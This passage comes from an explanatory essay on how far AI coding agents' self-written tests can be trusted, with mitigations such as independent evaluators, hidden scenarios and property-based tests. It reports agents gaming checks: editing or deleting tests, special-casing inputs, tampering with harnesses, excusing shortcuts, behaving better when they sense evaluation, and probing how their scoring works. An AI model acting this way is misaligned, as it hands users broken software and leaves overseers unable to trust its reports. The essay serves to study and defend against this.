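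The 14% and 25% rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find and left out crashes, and all five models are small or old compared with today's best. The difference between the two rates is better evidence than either rate alone, because both conditions used the same models and faults.

That difference measures the harm from seeing the faulty code, not the harm from having the same author, because the same model wrote both sets of tests. Even without the code, the models missed about 75% of the faults. They may have missed some by misreading the description in the same way again, and others by not trying the right input. Researchers could separate these causes by having a different model test the same faulty programs. For now, the main evidence that a model repeats a misreading without seeing its code is that separately written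 programs often fail on the same inputs.

### Reaching a fault without reporting it

A test can trigger a fault and still pass. Konstantinou and colleagues say that a test *triggers* a fault if it makes the faulty program give a wrong result. To *detect* the fault, the test must also check for the right result. On the booking site, a test that requests 10:30 triggers the fault, but it detects the fault only if it checks that the request is refused.

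Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. Models that had seen the code therefore often wrote tests that reached the faults but asserted the wrong results, which is why the researchers suspect that the assertions are the problem.

They also checked two other explanations. The first was that models write more tests when they see only the description, but they often wrote fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it had to check its work with questions, yet the smaller set caught more faults.

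The second is *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 97.4% when the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code and 97.3% when it wrote them from the description alone. Since the tests ran nearly every line in both cases, coverage can't explain much of the difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found only a weak relationship between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code. So 97% coverage on an agent's own tests doesn't show that their expected results are right.

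Konstantinou and colleagues didn't examine the assertions themselves, so they reached this explanation by elimination. *TestPrism* (2026) gives more direct support from a different set of tasks. It examined 286 failed attempts by models to write tests. Half failed because of faulty checks, 34.6% because the tests missed an important case, and 15.4% because of errors in running the tests. In one example of a missed case, the tests for a poker program never compared three of a kind with a straight that starts with an ace, so a program that counted this straight as a worthless hand passed.

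### Stronger models and bugs that people made

The Luxembourg result came from small models working on short exercises. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found much the same effect with 11 larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. The study used 233 real bugs from 17 Java projects, with the code from before and after the developers fixed each one. The bugs affected 318 methods, the named blocks of code that make up a Java program.

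When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests asserted the bug, meaning they passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed code, and only 2.98% caught it. When the models were given the fixed code, 0.46% of their tests asserted the bug and 8.51% caught it. Nobody has the fixed code when looking for a bug, so this comparison only shows how much the buggy code skews a model's tests.

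The researchers also tried conditions that a team could use in practice. In one, a model read the buggy code, described what it was probably meant to do, and then wrote the tests from that description. The table counts a method if at least one test caught its bug or asserted the buggy behavior, and averages the results over the models.

| What the model saw | Methods where a test caught the bug | Methods where a test asserted the bug |
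|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 14% | 20% |
| The buggy code and the description | 16% | 19% |
| Neither, only the method's name, inputs and surrounding code | 17% | 9% |
| Only the description | 23% | 15% |

The models did better when given neither the code nor a description than when given the buggy code. As in the Luxembourg study, adding a description to the code made little difference, while replacing the code with the description helped. The 14% and 23% are close to the Luxembourg figures of 14% and 25%, but this is partly luck, since the tasks, models and descriptions were different.

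People wrote these bugs, so no model was testing its own code. The results therefore support the claim that faulty code misleads the model testing it, even if somebody else wrote it. A team that asks a second model to write tests for an agent's code can expect some of the same problem.

Models with a larger share of tests that caught the bug when they saw the fixed code also tended to have a larger share that asserted the bug when they saw the buggy code (*r* = 0.72). On average, 4.6% of the tests by models that reason before answering asserted the bug, compared with 2.9% for the others. A model that is better at understanding code may also be better at writing tests that match a mistake in it. But all of these models are well behind the best current ones, and newer models may be less likely to assume the code they read is correct.

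About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they were harmless checks of correct behavior unrelated to the bug. If a team responded to the rest by deleting every test the model wrote for its own code, it would lose many useful regression tests.

### Choosing the expected result separately

When a model writes a whole test, it has to choose both an input and an expected result. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, studied only the second choice. They took developers' tests that exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini to write new ones. The test's steps already triggered the bug, so the model only had to supply the right result. An answer counted as correct if the completed test failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code.

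More context seemed to help, even though it came from the buggy version. But many answers failed because they didn't compile. The last column excludes those answers, using the published averages.

| What the model saw besides the test's steps | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | about 83% |
| The buggy method | 40.4% | about 68% |
| The whole class that contains the method | 53.6% | about 70% |

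Giving the model the whole class helped mainly by showing which names and functions it could use. Among the answers that compiled, those written without any of the buggy code were correct most often. This fits the other studies, but the bugs for which a model could write a working assertion without seeing the code may also have been easier.

Buggy code can also contain good information about what it was meant to do. In one example, a comment above the faulty method described it as making a deep copy, which is a duplicate unaffected by later changes to the original, but such changes did affect the copy. A model could write the correct assertion from the comment but not from the method's code.

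Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering made its results worse, because fewer of its answers compiled and those that did were less often correct. Both models are old, so newer ones would probably do better on both counts. Bodicoat and colleagues also didn't include any correct code, so every test exposed a bug. A model biased toward treating code as wrong could therefore have scored well, but it would raise many false alarms on ordinary code.

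*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* took the opposite approach and gave the models a requirement but no code. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five models, wrote checks that agreed with the requirement in 88.9% of cases and with the program in 85.9%. The requirement and the program agreed with each other in 95.8% of cases, so this 3-point gap could have been at most 4.2 points. DeepSeek-V3 therefore mostly followed the requirement where the two conflicted. Only the checks from Gemma-3n, one of the weakest models, agreed slightly more with the program than with the requirement.

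All five models did badly on a bug about choosing a number format by counting decimal digits, even though they had a written requirement and no faulty code to mislead them. If one of them had also written that code, its tests could easily have contained a similar mistake.

### How much a pass should change your mind

Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs an agent writes are faulty, and that correct programs always pass the agent's tests. If the tests catch 14% of the faulty programs, they catch 2.8 of the 20. The other 17.2 pass, along with the 80 correct ones. The share of passing programs that are faulty is then

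17.2 / (80 + 17.2) = 17.7%.

So a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 17.7%. If the tests catch 25% of the faulty programs, 15 of them pass, and the chance is 15/95, or 15.8%. In general, if a share *p* of programs is faulty and the tests catch a share *d* of those, the chance that a passing program is faulty is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The result depends heavily on *d*. If *d* is 85%, as it was for Claude Sonnet 5.5's tests in the study by Sion and April, a pass would lower the chance from 20% to 3.6%. But somebody else had planted the faults in that study, in services the model had understood. The tests may do much worse on faults that come from the model's own misunderstanding, so the 3.6% is a better guide to faults introduced by accident later than to mistakes that were there from the start.

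The 20% in this calculation is only an example, and the 14% and 25% come from the Luxembourg study, which used small models and hard faults. A team whose agent makes more obvious mistakes would learn more from a pass.

Some correct programs also fail, because some tests expect the wrong result. If 10% of correct programs failed, 72 of the 80 would pass, and the chance of a fault after a pass would be 17.2/89.2, or 19.3%. If correct programs failed as often as faulty ones, a pass would be no evidence of correctness.

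The calculation also assumes that the tests run once, but an agent usually keeps working until they pass. If the agent repairs every fault its tests catch, all 100 programs eventually pass, but 17.2 of them are still faulty at a 14% detection rate, or 15 at 25%. If it changes the tests instead, it removes fewer faults or none.

### What a pass misses, and what testing adds

The argument also requires that the test and the code contain the same mistake. If the model misreads the requirement differently the second time, the test fails and the agent can correct the mistake. Self-written tests can therefore improve the code even if a pass is weak evidence that the code is right.

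*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests and then the code, runs the tests, and may revise either for up to ten rounds. The researchers had it write 455 functions missing from eight Python projects and judged the results by the projects' own tests, which the agent couldn't see.

| Model | Writes the code once, without tests | Writes tests first, then revises both |
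|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 59.3% |

Some of the gain came from having more attempts, because the models also improved when they revised their code without writing tests. Asking for tests before the code, on its own, raised the share of correct solutions by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on a set of 224 programming problems. But the full method beat repeated revision without tests for all three models, so running and correcting the tests did help.

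Most of the functions that still failed had passed the agent's own tests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of the task, which affected both the code and the tests. This fits the argument, but the way the agent works also contributes. An agent that keeps going until its tests pass will leave behind the faults those tests don't catch, whether it misread the task or forgot a case. The high share of such failures therefore doesn't show how often the agent misread the task.

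### What 5,000 agent runs show

If writing tests often saved agents from their own mistakes, agents told not to write tests should solve noticeably fewer problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code change passes tests for that problem and for the project's existing behaviour.

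The researchers first examined 3,000 existing runs, in which six models had each worked on all 500 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and created new test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that tests are harmful.

The researchers then reran four of the models with different instructions, which added 2,000 runs. They asked two models that had written fewer tests to write more, and told two that had written many to write none.

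| Model | New instruction | Problems on which it started or stopped writing test files | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

The number of problems solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of these changes is statistically significant. The savings in tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for, were much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens and DeepSeek read 33% fewer. When GPT-5.2 had to create tests, it read 9% more tokens and wrote 20% more, but solved no more problems.

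Chen and colleagues rightly avoid concluding that the tests make no difference. Kimi K2 Thinking's result is consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points, or 32 problems, to a gain of 1.2 points. They also ran each model only once per instruction. GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, and some of these changes may be normal variation between runs.

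The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try a short command without saving it as a test file. The experiment therefore measures what new test files add to these checks, which may be much less than what testing adds overall. An agent building a new application has no existing tests to run, so its own tests may matter more.

The content of the files also helps to explain the small effect. The five models in the study that wrote tests regularly produced about 44,000 lines that printed a value and about 8,800 assertions. Most of the printed values were results, intermediate values or parts of objects. The agents were largely using these files to find out what the code did, as programmers do when debugging.

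An agent can learn a lot by printing values, including that it misunderstood the code. But a test file that only prints values finishes without an error even when the values are wrong, so an agent's report that the test ran successfully may mean only that the code didn't crash. Someone still has to judge whether the values are right, and in these runs the model that wrote the code did so.

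## When an agent changes the test to get a pass

An agent can get a false pass even when the test is right. Suppose somebody has already booked 10:00 to 11:00, and a colleague's test checks that the booking site refuses a request for 10:30 to 11:30. The agent's code accepts the request, so the test fails. The agent could fix the way the code compares times. It could also change the test to expect a confirmation, delete the test, or add a line to the site that refuses bookings at exactly 10:30. Any of these makes the failure go away, but unless the agent fixes the time comparison, the site still accepts a clashing booking at 10:45.

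Researchers call those three *reward hacking*, or gaming, meaning that the agent aims for a pass instead of the working software that a pass is supposed to indicate. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, distinguishes several forms. In test-oracle tampering, the agent changes what determines whether a test passes, such as an assertion, a skip or an expected output. In harness tampering, it changes the program or environment that runs the tests. The invented packages in Matter's experiments come close to this. In overfitting, it leaves the tests alone and fits the code to their particular inputs, as in the line about 10:30.

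Gaming and shared mistakes need different remedies. An agent that thinks "overlapping" means "starting at the same time" will probably write correct code once somebody explains the word. More explanation won't help much if the agent is gaming the colleague's test, because the test already contains the right answer. The team then has to change the agent's instructions, its incentives or its access to the tests.

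The agent's own notes don't always show which of the two happened. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by an AI-risk research institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. Models often present the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

### Edits that a careful programmer would also make

Many changes to tests are ordinary maintenance. Suppose the company decides that two teams may share its large hall. A test that checks that the site refuses the second team is then out of date, and deleting it is correct. Deleting the test hides a bug if nobody has changed the rule.

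Programmers also skip *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, so that these tests don't hold up everyone's work. But an occasional failure can also come from a real bug, such as one that appears only when two people press "Book" at the same moment. An agent that skips a test after one failure hasn't established that the test is flaky. To do that, it would at least have to rerun the test on unchanged code.

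It is also normal to replace a paid service with a *mock*, a stub that returns prepared responses, unless the test is about that service. For example, a test can't check how the site handles a declined card if the mock payment service always returns "paid".

When an edit to a test is legitimate, the agent can give a reason for it other than the failure, such as a changed rule or several runs with different results. Reporting the edit also helps, because the team can then reverse it. Somebody should look at any edit made only because the test was failing.

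### Why training can reward a weaker test

Developers train many coding models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a shortcut that passes them earns the same reward as a correct solution. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

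A rare shortcut can gain ground quickly on hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts pass 5% of the time, shortcuts pass 90% of the time, and the model takes a shortcut in 1 attempt out of 100. The shortcut's share of all rewarded attempts is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%.

If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the share would be about 1%. The danger is therefore greatest when honest attempts rarely pass and the tests are easy to get around.

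Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September report on the model's testing and training, describes something similar in tasks where models operate a computer through its screen. Some tasks opened on a login page but gave the model no login details, and training rewarded attempts that guessed them. Anthropic then tried its models on other tasks with a login page, and all of them tried to guess the details every time. About half of the computer-use environments rewarded shortcuts or allowed them. Anthropic had checked these environments using older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. The models didn't edit any tests here, but the cause is the same, because the reward depended on a check that the model could pass in the wrong way.

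### ImpossibleBench

Gaming is hard to count on ordinary tasks because an honest solution also passes the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. On the booking site, the description would still require the site to refuse overlapping bookings, but a test would expect it to accept one.

The researchers altered the tests for 103 hard programming-contest problems and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, making two versions of each. In the *one-off* version, one expected result is wrong. In the *conflicting* version, the test keeps the correct expected result but also requires a different one, so no straightforward program can satisfy both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that neither the original code nor the project's real fix passed the altered tests.

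The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore ignored its instructions, and the share of tasks it passed is its cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On average, the models tested cheated on 38% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

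Models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised the test or gave a different answer the second time. A reviewer who compares the old and new test files would catch most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but would miss much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

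#### What the cheating rate mixes together

Some of these edits made the test correct again. In one task, the altered test wrongly required two values to be different objects, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the assertion to require the same object. The model still broke an explicit rule, and the team would have learned about the bad test only if somebody read the change. But the edit did not harm the software, whereas code that recognises a test and returns a wrong answer adds a fault to it.

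Zhong and colleagues count both as cheating, and their category for edited tests doesn't separate repairs from new errors. The rates are therefore a good measure of how often agents ignore an instruction to stop, but a poorer measure of how often they would leave users with broken software. The limitation matters most for the Claude models, because they mainly edited tests.

#### Instructions, access and a way to stop

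On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest wording of the instructions and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code to fit it. The same change cut o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest wording arguably invited a violation, because it asked agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the request to pass all the tests.

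Instructions had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

| Conditions | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% | 55% |
| Strict instructions | 54% | 50% |
| Strict instructions and a way to stop and ask for a person | 9% | A much smaller fall than for GPT-5 |

Giving o3 a way to stop also lowered its rate from 49% to 12%. In Matter's experiments, a reporting tool had no effect on its own and worked best alongside a rule that named the forbidden behaviour. The instructions here already contained such a rule, so the two results are consistent.

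How often agents cheat also depends on their access to the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they did as well on unaltered tasks as with full access. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but models could still write code that treated the test as a special case.

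Zhong and colleagues found that on SWE-bench, the easier a task was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on the impossible version. They suggest this is because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

#### An excuse that another model accepted

The researchers also asked Claude models to read the records of these runs and pick out the cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

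One task was to stop a database tool from using two outdated option names. The altered test required the old name to take precedence when a user supplied both an old name and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility. Another Claude model accepted this explanation and missed that the code contradicted the purpose of the task.

Zhong and colleagues say that the first model may have invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. So even with the whole record, it can be hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake.

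ImpossibleBench tests what agents do when they can't pass honestly, which isn't the usual situation at work, so its rates don't measure how often everyday passes involve cheating. But agents also cheat when an honest pass is possible. The researchers read some of the suspicious runs on unaltered tasks, and most of those involved cheating, including edited tests.

### What has changed in newer models

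All the models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old, and some later ones do better. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a separate set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still did so on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

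In its September report, Anthropic measured cheating during training by having another model look for episodes in which Claude tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task. On a large group of coding tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating this way in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

The 0.06% success rate could easily give too favourable an impression, because it may reflect well-protected tasks as much as an honest model. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the models made an attempt in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Anthropic adds that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context. The figures concern agents that go looking for answers, so they don't show how often the model weakens a test.

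In 0.18% of training episodes, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic counted only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. These rates are more useful than the previous figure to a team that relies on an agent's summary of its work.

Other measurements don't show steady improvement. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found the highest cheating rate it had recorded, according to *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports far more reward hacking in newer models than in older ones, though the increase was smaller in GPT models. Under stricter test conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 91% to 82%. That comparison concerned access to known fixes, which a capable model is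 better at finding. A newer model may therefore cheat more where shortcuts are available, even if its training has made it less inclined to take them.

Instructions not to cheat help, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest, which nevertheless increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating took a different form, so banning one shortcut can lead an agent to try another.

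Agents have also tampered with evaluations outside such experiments. In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that five agents changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own computers in July.

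#### Models that recognise a test of their honesty

A falling cheating rate is good news only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is measuring it. peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

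On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in a coding task that was not designed to tempt agents to cheat.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% and 7% figures come from one task and one added line. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate on a benchmark like ImpossibleBench would be weaker evidence about a newer model than about an older one, because the newer model may behave better when it recognises the test.

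### When the agent wrote the test itself

An agent that weakens somebody else's test usually leaves a trace. When the repair agent in Lee's study replaced a check for exactly 5 with one that accepts nearly any number, anyone who compared the two versions of the file could see the change. If an agent writes a loose check from the start, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

The booking site's original test could have come about this way. The agent may have believed that only bookings with the same start time overlap, or it may have noticed that partial overlaps were harder to handle and written a test that avoided them. The test would be identical and would pass in either case.

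A rule against editing tests doesn't stop an agent from writing a new test and running that instead. *The Verification Horizon* quotes an agent that recalled an instruction not to modify the tests and decided to create and run a separate test file. This may have been ordinary debugging, and a new test is often useful. But if the agent then reports that "the tests pass", the reader needs to know which tests it means.

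This kind of gaming may be less common if training scores a model's code with tests that somebody else wrote. The model then gains nothing by writing a weak test, and a good one may help it find a fault before the code is scored. The incentive is worse if the reward, or the end of the task, depends on the agent's own tests passing. The agent can then finish with the least effort by writing an easy test, without tampering with anything.

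None of the rates above measure how often agents do this. ImpossibleBench gave agents tests that had already been altered, and Anthropic's count covers answers obtained from outside the task. Researchers could look for it by giving a model faulty code and asking it to write tests under two conditions. The requirement and the code would be the same in both, but in the first the task would end as soon as the tests passed, and in the second the result would have no consequences for the model. If the tests caught fewer faults in the first condition, that would be evidence of gaming, because a misreading should affect both conditions equally.

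## Ways to make the check more independent

When an agent tests its own work, one model usually reads the requirement, chooses the inputs, supplies the expected results and decides whether they are right. A team can give any of these jobs to something else, such as a new session, another model, an older program, a proof checker or a person.

### A new session or another model

The easiest step is to have the model write its tests in a new session, from the requirement alone, so that errors in the code can't carry over into the expected results. This takes little more than some extra tokens. In the study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, it raised the share of faults caught from about 14% to about 25%.

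Writing the tests first but in the same session probably helps less. The agent has no code to copy from when it writes the tests, but it then writes the code with those tests in view, so the same misreading can still end up in both files.

A model also keeps its habits in a new session. Using a different model should remove some of them, since voting among several models came closer to what independent programs would achieve than voting within one model did. The second model should work from the requirement too, because faulty code also misleads models that didn't write it.

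### An evaluator agent that uses the application

A separate agent can also test the finished application. Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran built a harness for this in early 2026, after finding that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through it with Playwright and grades it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what counts as done. They agreed on 27 criteria for one stage, which was building a level editor in a program for making video games.

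Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for the game maker to a single agent and to the harness. The single agent's version looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to any input. He could play the harness's games, although he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*.

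Each setup was run once, and the harness also had a planner that specified many more features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

Using a separate agent as the evaluator wasn't enough by itself. Early versions found real faults, decided they were minor and approved the work. They also rarely tested unusual cases. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the evaluator graded reasonably. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. The check's independence therefore came partly from his own judgement, written into the instructions.

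With Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model already did well alone, but still helped on harder ones. In a music program that cost $124 to build, the evaluator noticed that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. A team that wants to save money by skipping the evaluator has to know which tasks its model does reliably, and it can't learn that from the model's own tests.

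The evaluator also judges the work against a specification that another agent, the planner, wrote. If the planner takes "overlapping bookings" to mean bookings with the same start time, the generator will build that and the evaluator will approve it. Giving the evaluator the user's original request would help, as would having a person read the specification before the work starts.

### Tests that the coding agent can't see

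McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team at the software company StrongDM where agents write the code and no person reviews it. At first the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that only returned `true`, which is enough to pass some narrow tests.

The team replaced ordinary tests with *scenarios*, which describe how somebody would use the software from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* explains that the team hid them to keep the agents from memorising the answers. A model judges the runs, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The software runs against copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, which lets the team try thousands of scenarios an hour.

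The programmer Simon Willison says "the most consequential question in software development right now" is how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. StrongDM's approach guards well against gaming, because an agent can't easily fit its code to a scenario it hasn't read. Hiding the tests also reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, though agents solved fewer ordinary tasks.

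This approach protects less well against misread requirements. StrongDM shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so a model probably drafts at least some of them, and that model may misread a requirement in the same way as the coding agent. The copied services carry a similar risk. If the copy of Slack handles a deleted channel differently from the real Slack, software that works with the copy will pass the tests and then fail for customers.

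McCarthy doesn't report how many bugs the scenarios caught or missed. The approach is also expensive. He suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement.

The agent can also gradually learn what the hidden test scenarios contain if it gets a detailed report each time one fails. A team can limit this by reporting only which feature failed, or by keeping some scenarios for a final check before release.

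### Expected results that a person approves

A person can decide what is correct without reading any code. The agent lists concrete cases with the results it plans to check, and somebody who knows the requirement corrects them. Suppose a room is taken from 10:00 to 11:00, and the office manager goes through the agent's list:

| Request | Agent's proposed result | Office manager's answer |
|---|---|---|
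| 10:00–11:00 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10:30–11:30 | Accept | Refuse |
| 11:00–12:00 | Accept | Accept |
| 9:00–12:00 | Accept | Refuse |

This takes a minute or two and exposes the misreading immediately, but only if the list includes a case where the misreading changes the result. An agent that never considers partial overlaps might leave out both 10:30 and 9:00, so the manager should add a few cases, ideally ones that have caused trouble before.

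The manager could also skim the list and agree with everything. Hiding the agent's proposals until the manager has answered would prevent this. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) similarly advises reviewers to decide what a preview of a batch of record changes should contain before looking at it. If the job is to update two records, the reviewer writes down their names and expects no new records. A preview that shows an update to the wrong record then stands out, even if it looks tidy.

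### Standards and older programs

Sometimes a good oracle already exists. Many public formats and protocols have a *conformance suite*, a set of tests that any program using the format or protocol should pass. The people who wrote the suite have never seen the agent's code, so they can't have copied its mistakes. If the booking site exports its calendar in a standard format, such a suite can check the exported file, but it can't check which bookings the site should refuse. An agent may also have seen a public suite in training and could fit its code to the tests.

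An older program can also serve as the oracle. In *differential testing*, a tester gives two programs the same inputs and treats any difference between their outputs as a possible bug. This works especially well for rebuilding the source code of an old video game, because the developer can compile the new code and compare the result with the original game, whose behavior counts as correct even where it has bugs.

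A company replacing its old booking system could send last year's requests to both the old and new systems and compare the results. Somebody then has to decide whether each difference is a bug or a deliberate change, and the comparison won't reveal faults that both systems share. The new code must also be unable to call the old system, or an agent could match it perfectly by forwarding every request to it.

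Mughal and Bilal consider a separately developed program the most independent reference, ahead of comparing existing programs with each other. They add that a well-tested reference program can deserve more trust than a faulty specification.

*Verifying AI-Written Code* gives a small example of two programs that agree but are both wrong. A custom parser should have read a list of two groups of tags, but it flattened each group into a single piece of text. The library gray-matter read the same file correctly, so comparing the two outputs exposed the bug. The author then deliberately flattened the library's output too. The outputs now matched, and only an expected result written beforehand showed that both were wrong.

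The author had made this kind of mistake in a real tool that converts web pages. The converter and the program that checked it used the same rule to find the end of an article, so both could drop the same last paragraph. A team that asks an agent to write a second program as a check should therefore find out whether the agent reused part of the original.

### Properties that must always hold

A tester can often state a rule that every correct result must obey without knowing each result in advance. In *property-based testing*, a tool generates many inputs, usually at random, and checks the rule on each. For the booking site, the rule could be that no room ever has two bookings at the same moment. For every room *r* and time *t*,

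number of bookings *b* of room *r* with start(*b*) ≤ *t* < end(*b*) is at most 1.

Suppose the tool starts with an empty calendar and requests two one-hour bookings of the same room, each with a random start time on a quarter-hour between 9:00 and 16:45. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of start times. In 180 of them, the bookings overlap but start at different times, so the agent's code accepts both and breaks the rule. Each attempt therefore has about an 18% chance of finding the bug, and 20 attempts find it about 98% of the time, without anyone having to think of a start time such as 10:30.

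A rule that "no two bookings overlap" needs a definition of "overlap", and the agent might again define it as "starts at the same time". Counting the bookings at each moment, and checking that the room never has more than one, avoids the need for that definition. A site that refuses every request would still pass, so the test also needs a second rule, such as requiring the site to accept any request for a time when the room is free.

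Random inputs still cover only the cases that somebody thought to allow. The tool above never tries a booking that runs past midnight, so it would miss the fault in a site that compares times of day but ignores dates. A *metamorphic relation*, a rule that compares two related runs, could catch it. Here, the rule is that moving both bookings by the same number of hours should not change whether they clash. If a room is booked from 10:00 to 12:00, the site correctly refuses a second booking from 10:30 to 11:30. Moved thirteen hours later, the bookings run from 23:00 to 01:00 and from 23:30 to 00:30, and the site accepts the second one. The different results expose the fault even if the tester has no definition of a clash.

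Such rules take some thought to write but little effort to run. Models may also be able to find violations of rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find faults where software breaks an implicit rule without crashing. The simplest worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the work found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. People had already examined all of this software closely, so a model's general knowledge of how programs should behave can clearly help find bugs.

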